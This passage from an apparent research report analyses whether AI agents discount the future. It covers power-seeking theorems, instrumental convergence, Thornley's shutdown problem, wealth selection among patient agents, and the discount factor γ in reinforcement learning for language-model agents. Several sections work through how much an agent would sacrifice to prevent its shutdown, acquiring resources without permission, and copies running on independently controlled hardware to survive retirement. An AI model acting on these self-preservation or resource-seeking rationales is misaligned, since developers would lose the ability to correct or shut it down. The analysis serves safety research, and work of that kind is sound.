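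The theorems concern what "most" reward functions make optimal. Turner and colleagues take a reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to the states. One action tends to be optimal over another if at least as many of these versions favour it as favour the other. Their first main result is that an action tends to be optimal over another if it leads to a copy of everything the other offers, plus further options. This holds at every γ between 0 and 1, so even a very impatient agent would tend to keep its options open in such cases. But few environments have the exact symmetry that the result requires.

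The second main result covers many more environments, but only at γ = 1, where the agent maximises its average reward and ignores anything temporary. Such agents tend to end up in larger sets of final states. Shutdown is a single final state, and the agent can usually reach many others by staying active, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghosts, even though few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

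Suppose an agent can go left into a shutdown state, or right along a corridor to three rooms, and can stay in any of the rooms forever. The shutdown state, the corridor and the rooms all have random rewards between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 the agent compares only the shutdown state with the first step of the corridor, so it goes right half the time. At γ = 1 it goes right unless the shutdown state has the highest reward of the four final states, so it goes right three quarters of the time. The longer the corridor, the closer γ must be to 1 for the rooms to affect the agent's choice.

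Turner and colleagues proved that power changes continuously with γ, so an action that gains strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They did not prove a similar result about which actions are optimal. They conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Gaining power is not always optimal, even at γ = 1. In one of their examples, one action gives the agent a power of 3/4 and the other gives it 2/3, but the second action is optimal for two thirds of random reward functions.

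Turner and colleagues say that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. Many real tasks give the agent incomplete information, trained systems rarely find the optimal policy, and designers do not pick reward functions at random. The more important limitation for the question of time preference is that the theorems take the discount factor γ as an input. They show what an optimal agent with a given γ would tend to do, but provide no evidence about which γ a real system would have.

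### Gallow's doubts about convergence

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, distinguishes between a means being valuable to have and being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but most don't try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. To predict that an AI will seek resources, we need to know what it would have to give up to get them. In one of Gallow's examples, an AI's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Developing advanced technology or hoarding resources would be irrational for this AI, since you would have to wait longer for the milk.

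Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we know nothing about, and models our ignorance by assigning a random desirability to every way the world could go. In any single decision, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of two options. With three or more options, she is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. She also tends to keep the same desires and to make choices that leave her with more choices later. Gallow finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources, technology or better reasoning, and concludes that these results at best weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

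Sia's tendency to keep her options open depends on how much she discounts the future. An earlier draft, Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?*, describes a game that offers Sia a different prize each day and ends when she takes one. If she can commit to a plan, she will almost certainly wait on the first day, because only one of the many plans is to take the first prize. With ten prizes, her chance of taking it is one in ten. But if each prize is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, and she halves its value for every day she has to wait, her chance of taking the first prize is about 73%.

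Sia, the agent in Gallow's model, has no discount rate, because how much she wants something on Monday is no guide to how much she wants it on Tuesday. One objection to his argument is that real agents would value similar worlds in similar ways. An agent that wants a theorem proved on Monday would probably also want it proved on Tuesday, so if it failed on Monday, it would have some reason to still be around on Tuesday. The strength of that reason depends on how much less the agent cares about Tuesday.

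*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) builds on Gallow's argument and says that we can predict an AI's behaviour from what most goals would favour only if we make assumptions about how the AI learns and about its training environment. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) likewise treats instrumental convergence as holding only under certain conditions, and says that the philosophical critiques change what researchers need to show without removing the safety concern. Its test has six types of task, and a second AI model scores each answer for signs of instrumentally convergent reasoning. Such a score would show how often a system reasons this way but not how patient it is, because an impatient system that saw large, quick gains could score the same as a patient one.

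### Whether long-term concern comes with capability

Some people think capable agents converge on caring about the long term. One participant in online debates about AI safety argued that an agent could be highly capable and discount steeply, but that this would be very unnatural. To deal with a rock for even a few seconds, an agent needs to understand that it is a lasting object with a fixed shape, and this understanding works just as well over ten years. Likewise, the thinking an agent uses to make things happen soon also works for making them happen later. The participant doubted that anyone knows how to separate thinking about long-term outcomes from caring about them, and predicted that if we searched for programs that could think about such outcomes, the first thousand we found would also care about them.

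Others replied that a system might understand that the rock will last for a thousand years and not care. They gave the example of an AI that would rather have one paperclip now than a hundred in a minute. By the orthogonality thesis, such a system could be very intelligent, and plenty of clever people are short-sighted. The first participant accepted that such a system was possible, but argued that if it would have no reason to gather resources or resist shutdown, building it must be at least as hard as building a system without those tendencies.

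The argument about rocks shows that an agent needs long-range knowledge, but not that it must make long-range sacrifices. An actuary can estimate how many of today's thirty-year-olds will be alive in sixty years without wanting to give up anything for them. The claim about the first thousand programs is a prediction about what a search, such as training, would find, and the participant gave no experimental evidence for it. The prediction may be right if developers train systems on long projects, because a system that cared only about the next minute might not finish them. It is less convincing for systems trained on short tasks.

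Another participant suggested that a rational agent's discount rate should match a real-world rate, such as the rate at which paperclips decay or the real interest rate. Decay and interest can change the effective discount rate, but not ρ.

A separate exchange was about whether rationality requires a long horizon. One participant argued that an agent that cared only about the next hundred-millionth of a second could still be rational and competent, though its preferences would be strange. People also have preferences with deadlines, such as wanting to eat ice cream in the next half hour. The participant added that nobody is likely to build a superintelligent system with such a short horizon, because human preferences extend much further into the future and people will try to build systems that serve them.

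The other side pointed out that a short horizon can make preferences inconsistent. Both sides eventually agreed that this is true only of a horizon that keeps moving forward, like that of Lattimore and Hutter's agent. They still disagreed about whether an agent could have a fixed deadline in practice, since it can only estimate the time from what it observes. If an agent with a moving horizon could rewrite itself, it would have a reason to fix its horizon in place, but not to make it longer.

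### Goal preservation and impatience

Omohundro and Bostrom both include goal preservation, but not patience, in their lists of things that almost any agent would want. Goal preservation protects an impatient agent's goals as much as a patient one's, as in the earlier case of the AI that valued a discounted total of theorems.

Suppose an agent can have 1 unit a year from now on, or nothing for ten years and then 1.5 units a year. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, it values the first option at 10 and the second at about 5.2. If it changed its discount factor to 0.99, it would later choose to wait, and so lose almost half the value by its current standard. An agent that starts with a factor of 0.99 values the options at 100 and about 136, so it would lose about 36 by becoming impatient. Each agent therefore has a reason to keep its current discount factor. If instrumental convergence makes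 goals stable, an AI will keep whatever rate of pure time preference it has when it becomes able to protect its goals.

Bostrom's exceptions to goal preservation include changing one's goals to win the trust of partners, which could favour patience, and discarding a part of one's goals that takes more resources to store than it is worth. The second seems irrelevant here, because a discount rate is a single number and takes up almost no space.

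*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rational agents need not preserve their goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to pursue a goal it has. If this is right, an agent's discount rate could drift without the agent being irrational, but it could rise as easily as fall. An agent that wants a particular outcome and foresees the drift would still often have a reason to prevent it, since the drift would make that outcome less likely.

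### Patience and the shutdown button

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley 2024) describes the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems showing that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether someone presses the button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. He also finds a trade-off between patience and safety, since more patient agents will sacrifice more to influence whether someone presses the button later.

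Suppose an agent receives 1 unit of reward a year, and its developers will shut it down in ten years unless it gives up some reward now to prevent this. If its yearly discount factor is γ, the rewards it would lose are worth γ¹⁰/(1 − γ) today. That is about 90 years' worth of reward if γ is 0.99, about three and a half years' worth if γ is 0.9, and less than a day's worth if γ is 0.5.

A steep discount rate therefore protects against attempts to prevent a distant shutdown, but much less against attempts to prevent an immediate one. If the developers are about to press the button, the agent with a discount factor of 0.5 stands to lose only two years' worth of reward, but that is everything it cares about. The most patient agent would lose 100 years' worth. Steep discounting also makes an agent less useful. Developers who want an AI to work on a ten-year research project need it to care somewhat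 about the tenth year, unless they can reward each stage separately. Thornley's result on patience concerns agents that are patient enough to be useful.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind the first theorem. The agent's preference between two options must not depend on what else is available, its preferences must not form a cycle, and it must plan by working backwards from its last decision. The theorem also covers agents that prefer being shut down, which will try to get someone to press the shutdown button. A patient agent of this kind would give up more to bring about a later shutdown than an impatient one.

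How much reward an agent would give up to avoid a distant shutdown is better evidence of its patience than whether it seeks power. In the ten-year example, agents with discount factors (γ) of 0.99 and 0.9 would both give up one year's reward to stay on, but only the first would give up five years' reward. To estimate γ from such a choice, a researcher would also need to know what rewards the agent expected after the ten years, since an agent that expected them to grow a thousandfold would give up much more at either discount factor.

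## Whether patient agents end up with most of the resources

Suppose AI agents start out with many different rates of pure time preference, and none of them ever changes its rate. The impatient ones will spend their resources sooner, so after long enough the patient ones may own most of what is left. If so, we could expect the most influential agents to be patient, even though no agent had become more patient.

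### Ramsey's two classes

Ramsey ended his 1928 article with the idea that patient families end up with most of the resources. By the Keynes–Ramsey rule, a family saves if its rate of pure time preference, ρ, is below the interest rate, and its spending rises over time. If its ρ is above the interest rate, it uses up its capital and borrows as much as anyone will lend, and its spending falls towards the least it can live on.

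Ramsey then imagined a country of families that live for ever, each discounting future wellbeing at its own constant rate. A family whose rate was below the interest rate would keep raising its spending until it reached bliss, which he assumed a finite income could buy. A family whose rate was above the interest rate would keep cutting its spending until it reached the minimum. Society would therefore settle into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

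Ramsey reasoned only about a society that had already stopped changing. In *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, Becker (1980) proved a version of the result for that case, assuming nobody can borrow. The most patient household owns all the capital, and every other household lives on its wages. Each extra unit of capital earns less than the last, so the most patient household keeps saving until the return on capital, after wear and tear, falls to its own ρ. At that return, every other household would rather spend than save.

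Who ends up with the capital depends only on the ranking of the rates. If three households have rates of 1%, 3% and 10%, the return settles at 1%, and the second household ends up with as little capital as the third. If the most patient household had a rate of 8%, it would still own all the capital, and the return would settle at 8%. This kind of selection leaves patient owners only if some agents were patient to begin with.

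Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that a society reaches Becker's end state in a model with continuous time. Whatever the starting distribution, the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time. Economists have found exceptions in models that move in separate periods, including one in which the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital.

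Mitra and Sorger also describe a 1982 result by Truman Bewley, in which households can borrow freely against their future income. The less patient households end up consuming nothing, because they have already spent their future wages. An AI agent that could sign away its future output would be closer to Bewley's households than to Becker's.

### How long the patient need

Ramsey thought an economy might take centuries to settle. We can work out the time in a simple case. Take an agent with logarithmic utility, which gains equally from each doubling of its consumption (η = 1), and suppose it lives only on its wealth W. If the interest rate is r, the same rule makes its consumption grow at r − ρ a year, so at time t it is c₀e^((r−ρ)t), where c₀ is its consumption now. Discounted at the interest rate, that is worth c₀e^(−ρt) today, which adds up over all future time to c₀/ρ. The plan should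 use exactly the wealth the agent has, so

c₀ = ρW

The agent spends the share ρ of its wealth each year, whatever the interest rate, and its wealth grows at r − ρ.

At 5% interest, the wealth of an agent with a ρ of 1% grows at 4% a year, and that of an agent with a ρ of 3% grows at 2%. If each starts with 100 units, after a century the patient agent has about 5,460 and the impatient one about 739. The patient agent holds about 7 times as much after one century and about 55 times as much after two. After two centuries the impatient agent is richer too, but its share has shrunk from a half to less than a fiftieth.

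The interest rate cancels out of this comparison. The patient agent's wealth relative to the other's grows at the difference between their rates of time preference, so a boom that doubled everyone's returns would not make the patient agent pull ahead any faster. The table shows how long the more patient of two agents takes to hold most of their combined wealth if they start with equal amounts.

| Difference in ρ | Years to hold 90% | Years to hold 99% |
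|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | about 2,200 | about 4,600 |
| 2 percentage points | about 110 | about 230 |
| 10 percentage points | about 22 | about 46 |
| 30 percentage points | about 7 | about 15 |

Very steep discounters would lose their share of the wealth within a couple of decades, but moderate ones would take much longer to lose theirs. After fifty years, the agent with a ρ of 3% in the example would still hold more than a quarter of the wealth, although it gives a benefit due in fifty years a weight of only about 0.22. An agent with ρ = 0 would spend nothing and so gain on everyone else, like the agent with the doubling resource that always preferred to wait another year.

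### Other ways to stay rich

Patience is only one factor in how fast wealth grows. An agent with a ρ of 3% that earned 7% on its investments would keep up with one that had a ρ of 1% and earned 5%.

Accurate beliefs matter in a similar way. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, studied markets where people can trade on every possible event. They showed that when nobody can gain without someone else losing, as in the equilibrium of such markets, discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives. All else equal, the market favours people who learn from evidence and give the truth some probability from the start.

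Suppose two agents with logarithmic utility can bet each year on the toss of a fair coin. The patient one, with a ρ of 1%, believes that heads will come up 60% of the time, and the impatient one, with a ρ of 3%, knows that the coin is fair. The patient agent's mistaken bets slow the growth of its wealth relative to the other's by about 2% a year, which cancels the advantage it gets from patience. If it believed heads would come up 65% of the time, its relative growth would slow by about 4.7% a year, and the impatient agent would end up with nearly all the wealth. The agent that survives in this kind of market might therefore be an impatient one that forecasts well.

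The curvature of an agent's utility can also affect how fast its wealth grows. Tannira and Bettencourt write the Keynes–Ramsey rule as consumption growth of (r − ρ)/η, where r is the interest rate, ρ is the rate of pure time preference and η is the curvature. At 5% interest, an agent with a ρ of 3% and an η of ½ spends 1% of its wealth each year and its wealth grows at 4%, the same as for an agent with a ρ of 1% and logarithmic utility (η = 1). Curvature does not appear in Blume and Easley's result because total consumption in their economies has an upper limit. But *Market selection in large economies* (2019) finds that curvature matters even under such a limit if each trader is a tiny part of the market, since one trader's consumption can then grow without bound.

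Blume and Easley found that markets may not favour accurate beliefs when people cannot trade on every event. An AI agent would probably face many events it could not trade on, such as its developer deciding to retire it.

### Why natural selection produced impatience

Natural selection also favours whatever grows fastest, yet humans discount the future. Biologists and economists have tried to derive the human discount rate from evolution, and most of their models give a positive one.

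Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, start with a population where each person's risk of dying is independent of everyone else's. Suppose the population grows 1% a year and each person has a 3% annual risk of dying. Someone who puts off having a child for ten years has about a 26% chance of dying first, and the child will be born into a population about a tenth larger. To leave the same share of descendants, that person would need about 1.5 children later for each child now. Selection therefore favours people who discount later births at 4% a year, the population growth rate plus the death rate. Tannira and Bettencourt derive the same sum when working out the age at which an animal should stop growing and start to breed.

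Robson and Samuelson cite estimates that yearly mortality in our evolutionary past ranged from 1% for ten-year-olds to 4% for sixty-year-olds, with population growth close to zero over two million years. These rates are too low to account for the time preference of 12% to 20% a year that some studies find in people today. Robson and Samuelson suggest that shared risks explain part of the gap. If 1% of a population dies in most years, but a disaster kills half of it about once in fifty years, average mortality is about 2%. Disasters slow long-run growth by more than they raise average mortality, because a population that has halved must double to recover. If long-run growth is zero, selection in this example favours a discount rate of about 2.4%.

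Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, reached a similar figure by a different argument. A mother can use a resource now or save it for her daughter, who will be the same age a generation later. Because the daughter shares half of her genes, saving passes on at least as many genes only if the benefit at least doubles. If a generation lasts 28.9 years, that requires a return of ln 2/28.9, or about 2.4% a year, which is close to long-run interest rates.

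Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment on *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, argue that this prediction does not follow. A mother of 20 might save for a newborn daughter for twenty years, and a mother of 30 for thirty. Both would need the benefit to double, which requires an interest rate of 3.5% a year in the first case and 2.3% in the second, so no single rate fits both. They also show that Rogers measured a child's evolutionary value in a way that ignores the advantage of inheriting more. These objections undermine the figure of 2.4%, though Robson and Szentes endorse the general approach of deriving preferences from biology.

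### Software that does not age

Some assumptions behind these models fail for software. Rogers's factor of two comes from sexual reproduction, but a copy of an AI system shares everything with the original. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* finds that in a one-sex model, the interest rate equals the population growth rate, with nothing added for diluted kinship. Rogers also calculates that a woman of 20 should value help with surviving at 40 about half as much as the same help now, partly because she has fewer fertile years left at 40. A program, however, can be as easy to copy in its fortieth year as in its first.

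In Robson and Samuelson's basic model, selection favors a discount rate equal to the death rate plus the population growth rate, and a lower death rate leaves that sum unchanged. If mortality falls from 3% to 2% and people have as many children as before, the population grows at 2% instead of 1%, and the sum is still 4%. For the same reason, the fact that software does not die would not by itself bring the rate to zero. If a line of AI copies grew by 30% a year and none were deleted, selection would favor discounting later copies at 30%.

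This rate measures the growth an agent gives up by copying itself late. Early copies can make further copies, just as early savings earn interest, so an AI system with no pure time preference that cared only about the state of the world in 2090 would still want to copy itself early. In people, the pressure to reproduce early seems to have produced impatience itself. Robson and Samuelson suggest that evolution gave us tastes for food, shelter and status because this was easier than making us calculate the reproductive effects of every choice. A capable AI system can calculate the advantage of acting early, so it could behave as selection requires even with ρ = 0.

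Shared risk probably applies more strongly to software than to animals. A developer that retires a model usually retires all its copies, whereas a harsh winter spares some deer. In the extreme case that Robson and Samuelson describe, where everyone survives or dies together, a population is certain to go extinct eventually, even if its average growth rate is positive. Patience would not save such a line of copies, but running on hardware controlled by several independent organisations might.

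### Who owns the wealth and who chooses the systems

The argument from wealth assumes that savers keep what they save. Ramsey assumed that no misfortune would destroy savings and that no later generation would selfishly consume them, and he considered wars and earthquakes his most serious omission. Suppose the agent with a ρ of 1% faces a 2% chance each year that someone will shut it down and take all it owns, and it cares only about what it consumes while it is running. It will spend 3% of its wealth a year, so its wealth will grow no faster than that of a secure agent with a ρ of 3%, and it will eventually lose everything.

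Wealth must also outlast its owner or pass to someone equally patient. In a version Ramsey considered, where people take no interest in their heirs, even the patient ones spend their savings before they die, so no fortune grows for centuries. Software that runs unchanged for a very long time would be more like his immortal families than humans are. But developers often replace their systems, and a less patient successor might spend the wealth it inherited.

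The money that today's AI systems earn goes to the companies that build and use them, so a patient system cannot build up a fortune by saving. It could try to acquire resources without permission, since resources are useful for almost any goal, but a developer that noticed would have a good reason to take the system out of use.

Developers and customers select which AI agents get used. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes the economist Armen Alchian's 1950 argument that markets select firms that make a profit, whatever reasoning led them to it. Buyers of AI systems similarly pay for results and have little reason to care how much a system values outcomes in 2090. Over a four-hour task, an agent that discounts at 10% a year and one that does not discount at all differ by less than 0.01% in the weight they give to the outcome. No customer could notice the difference,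 so choosing between systems on such tasks would hardly affect agents' discount rates.

If two assistants give equally good answers and one takes an hour longer, most people will use the faster one, and developers who respond to this will favour systems that treat delay as bad. Such a system could learn only that customers want their answers soon, without minding delay in general, or it could learn to care less about anything that comes later. An agent that reduced the value of every outcome by 5% for each hour of delay would value an outcome half as much if it came about 14 hours later, and would care almost nothing about a promise due next month.

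## The discount factor in reinforcement learning

Developers who want faster systems can also reward speed during training. In reinforcement learning, a discount factor γ below 1 makes a success count for more when it takes fewer steps. For some systems, the γ set in the training code nearly determines how much less the trained system cares about the future, but the link is much weaker for the language models behind today's AI agents.

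### How γ enters training

At each step of an episode, the system takes an action and receives a reward, which is often zero. The algorithm then computes a return for each step, the discounted sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose an episode has three steps and the only reward is 1 at the last step. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The simplest algorithms make each action more likely in proportion to its return, so the first action gets 81% as much credit as the last. With γ = 1, all three get the same credit. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), which presents software for training language-model agents, uses a version that subtracts the average return first, so actions with below-average returns become less likely.

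Many algorithms also learn a value function V(s), an estimate of the return to expect from situation s. They can improve it without waiting for the end of the episode. When the system moves from s to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r, the algorithm updates its estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α is the learning rate, a small number that sets how far each update moves the estimate. Suppose V(s) is 5, V(s′) is 6 and the reward is 0. With γ = 0.99, the update raises V(s) toward 5.94, while with γ = 0.5 it lowers V(s) toward 3. Over many updates, value spreads back from a reward to the situations that led to it, shrinking by a fraction 1 − γ at each step.

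The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …, which comes to 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps hold about 63% of the total weight, and a large enough reward 500 steps away can still change a decision. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) describes some planning algorithms that simulate only as far ahead as the effective horizon.

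### Why engineers set γ below 1

One reason to use a discount factor γ below 1 is that it keeps the sum of rewards finite even if the task never ends. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives controlling the temperature of a data centre as an example of such a task. Engineers can also use γ to represent a constant chance that the task will end early. But if the simulated task already ends at random, a γ below 1 counts the same risk twice.

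Discounting also reduces noise. The rewards that follow an action depend partly on luck and on later actions, so a distant reward is weak evidence of whether the action was good. If each step's reward includes independent random noise with a variance of 1, the noise in the undiscounted return from the first step of a 1,000-step episode has a variance of 1,000, compared with about 50 at γ = 0.99. But discounting also leads the algorithm to give too little credit to actions whose benefits come late.

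When data are scarce, a system can do better by planning with a lower γ than the one its designers will judge it by. Jiang and colleagues explain that the lower γ helps prevent overfitting, or learning accidents of the data instead of real patterns. They fixed the rewards in an environment and counted the policies that could be best under at least one set of rules for how the environment responds to actions. At γ = 0, only the policy that always takes the highest immediate reward can be best (assuming no ties). The number of possible best policies never falls as γ rises, and when γ is close to 1, almost every policy can be best. With more policies to choose from, a planner with little data is more likely to pick one that looks good in the data but isn't.

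They tested this in 1,000 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. The agent estimated how each environment worked from between 5 and 50 short samples of experience, planned with some γ, and was then scored using γ = 0.99. On average, the best γ for planning was only between about 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose as the agent got more data. The effective horizon is 2.5 steps at γ = 0.6 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99, so the agents did better on a long-horizon score by planning over a much shorter horizon.

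Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for the update above, lowering γ is equivalent to keeping it high and adding a penalty for large value estimates, once the engineer rescales the rewards and the learning rate. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9, for example, is equivalent to adding a penalty of 0.05 times the square of each estimate. An engineer who added this penalty without thinking about time preference could therefore produce the same system as one who deliberately set a low γ. Both systems would be equally impatient if they used those value estimates to choose their actions. A low γ in the training code is thus poor evidence of what the engineer wanted, but the engineer's reasons don't affect how the system behaves.

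A low γ can also make learning harder. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a task in which always going left is the best policy at every γ, yet low values of γ did badly when rewards were rare and the system had to approximate its value function. But Naik and colleagues say that most algorithms that learn discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) notes that over long horizons the best action may be worth barely more than the next best, so small estimation errors can lead the system to choose wrongly. Engineers therefore choose γ largely by trying several values and keeping the one that works best.

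### Steps, turns and clock time

In many video game experiments, the system chooses an action about 15 times a second, so at γ = 0.99 the half-life of 69 steps is less than five seconds. A system that applied this rate to everything would give an event one hour away a weight of about 10⁻²³⁶.

OpenAI Five, a 2018 system that played the video game Dota 2, was an early example of a longer horizon. During training, OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997. The system acted about 7.5 times a second, so the delay that halved a reward's weight rose from about 46 seconds to about five minutes. Even then, a win forty minutes away had less than 0.005 times the weight of an immediate one. OpenAI also gave the system smaller rewards during the game, such as for earning gold, so it didn't have to learn everything from the final result.

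For a language model, a step could be a token (a word or part of a word), a whole response, or an entire interaction with many responses and tool uses. If each token were a step, the first token of a 1,000-token answer would get less than 0.005% of the credit for a reward at the end with γ = 0.99. Liu and colleagues say that successful training of this kind tends to use γ = 1, and they cite the report on DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

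They also describe how a popular method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works with agents that take many turns. The system attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares the scores of the attempts. Every turn in an attempt gets the same credit, so γ is in effect 1 over turns as well as tokens. *Turn-PPO* (2025) instead treats each turn as one step, because treating every token as a step makes it harder to learn a value function for tasks with many turns. Treating turns as steps also lets engineers discount from one turn to the next. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) uses this discounting on the grounds that the order of the turns matters.

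A per-turn discount depends on the number of turns, not on how much time passes. If an agent starts a six-hour computation and waits for the result, this may count as a single turn, the same as looking up a date. With γ = 0.95 per turn, training favours finishing in fewer turns, even if each turn takes longer. If a system kept a fixed discount rate per step after training, it would also discount the future more steeply per hour when run on faster hardware.

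### What happens when researchers vary γ

Liu and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each guess, the model learned whether the number was larger or smaller. The best strategy is binary search, always guessing the middle of the remaining range. With lower values of γ, the trained model used fewer turns and approached the optimum they give, about 5.6. They say that only a γ below 1 led the model to binary search, because at γ = 1 a slow success gets the same reward as a quick one.

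*PORTool* (2025) compared four settings of the discount factor γ in training a model to answer questions with several tools. Setting γ = 0.95 gave the most correct answers and the fewest tool calls. With γ = 1, the model tended to make more calls than it needed. With γ = 0, the earlier steps received no credit for a correct final answer, so the model learned slowly.

Discounting has hurt performance more on longer tasks. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, trained agents in AppWorld, a simulated environment where tasks can require dozens of operations across several apps. Their method runs the task's automatic checks after every turn and rewards the turn for any increase in the share of checks passed. A competing method, GiGPO, used the same progress rewards with its usual γ of 0.95. With the largest model, GiGPO completed 57% of the standard test tasks, compared with 75% for plain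 GRPO and 79% for the new method, which uses γ = 1. Ma and colleagues attribute GiGPO's poor result to its discount factor. When they added discounting to their method, agents made shorter attempts and failed more of the hard tasks at all three model sizes. In a 40-turn task, a γ of 0.95 gives the first turn only about 14% of the credit for the final success.

The next table shows what *Back to the Definition* (2026) found when it varied the per-step γ on two benchmarks. In ALFWorld, an agent does household tasks in a text simulation, and in WebShop, it shops on a simulated website. The half-lives are calculated from γ.

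| γ | Half-life in steps | ALFWorld score | WebShop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 95.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 96.1 | 79.2 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 96.4 | 78.1 |
| 0.97 | 23 | 96.9 | 80.5 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 96.9 | 81.0 |

Higher values of γ generally did better, but changing the half-life more than twentyfold moved the ALFWorld score by little more than one point. If agents directly adopted γ as a preference, those at the top and bottom of the table would weigh anything 50 steps away very differently, yet their scores barely differ.

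These experiments suggest that many of today's agents learn with γ = 1 and most others with a γ of at least 0.95 per turn. The evidence comes from published research, mostly on small open models, and the companies with the most capable systems rarely publish this setting.

Engineers can also encourage speed without discounting. They can subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every token or turn, or limit the number of turns in an attempt. Liu and colleagues report that earlier work with GRPO adjusted this limit to make agents more efficient. These methods penalize work or set a deadline, but neither makes a benefit worth less because it comes later. An agent that counted each of its own turns as a loss of 0.1 would have no reason to care less about a benefit that arrives in 2090, provided that getting it took no extra turns.

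### Systems that discount when they act

In some systems, γ affects every choice. A Q-learning system, for example, learns the discounted value of each action in each situation, then picks the action with the highest value. Naik and colleagues describe a task with two loops, where going left gives a reward of 1 immediately and going right gives a reward of 2 after five steps. The system goes left at γ = 0.5 and right at γ = 0.99. Its effective discount rate comes directly from γ, whatever its engineers intended.

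The same is true of systems that plan ahead with a discount. Tannira and Bettencourt work out when such a system should give up immediate reward to learn something. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.5, and another has a 10% chance of always paying 1 and a 90% chance of always paying nothing. Trying the second machine once costs 0.4 on average, but adds an expected 0.05 on every later turn. At γ = 0.9 the later gains are worth 0.45, so the system tries it. At γ = 0.8 they are worth only 0.2, so it never learns whether the second machine is good.

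*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) found a similar effect in planning agents. It compared an agent that planned only for reward with one that also received a bonus for reducing its uncertainty. In two tasks where gathering several observations was useful, the agents behaved identically at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the success rate of the agent with the bonus was 7 percentage points higher in one task and 22 points higher in the other.

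### Systems that only learned under a discount

A language-model agent is a network that produces text and tool calls, and it usually does not calculate discounted values when it acts. The training algorithm used γ to set how much credit each action received, and the value function, if there was one, only guided training.

The simplest argument that this network has a pure time preference is that training selects for high discounted returns. If training with γ = 0.99 worked perfectly, the network would by definition make the same choices in training situations as an agent with a pure time preference of about 1% per step. The further claim is that it would also make such choices in other situations, because it had acquired the preference itself.

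Alex Turner, who worked on the power-seeking theorems, disputed this kind of inference in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that reward strengthens whatever in the system led to the rewarded action, and that the system need not come to want reward. For example, a robot rewarded for putting litter in a bin might end up wanting clean floors, or simply have a habit of picking things up. The argument applies even more strongly to γ, because a system might observe its rewards but never observes γ, which only affects how much the algorithm strengthens each action.

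Turner's argument leaves open what the system does learn. If the training tasks often made the system trade various delays against rewards of various sizes, training would favour a general tendency to discount, because it would do better than any fixed habit. But in most of the agent experiments above, the reward for success does not grow with time, so the agent only has to learn not to waste turns. Binary search is a good way to find a number whether or not the agent minds waiting. Liu and colleagues' experiment measured how many turns the model took and did not test whether it would have accepted a longer game for a larger prize.

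Naik and colleagues raise a different problem, with tasks that never end. The best policy under discounting is usually defined as one that has the highest discounted value in every situation. A small system that stores a separate choice for every situation can always find such a policy. A neural network can't represent every possible policy, so it usually can't represent the best one. Of the policies it can represent, one may do better in some situations and another in others, and the definition doesn't determine which is better overall.

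If one ranks the policies by averaging their discounted values over the situations the system actually encounters, γ doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose the system receives a reward of 1 at step 1,000. This adds 1 to the value of the situation at step 1,000, γ to the value one step earlier, γ² to the value two steps earlier, and so on. The total is almost exactly 1/(1 − γ), as it is for a reward at step 2,000. The ranking therefore depends only on the average reward per step. Naik and colleagues conclude that under this ranking γ is a setting of the algorithm, not part of the goal.

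This undermines the idea that a network trained on an endless task is maximising a discounted sum and must therefore discount the future in the same way. This point matters less for most language-model agents, because their tasks end. Naik and colleagues accept that the total reward in an episode is then a natural objective, which lets us compare any two policies.

### A task with two routes

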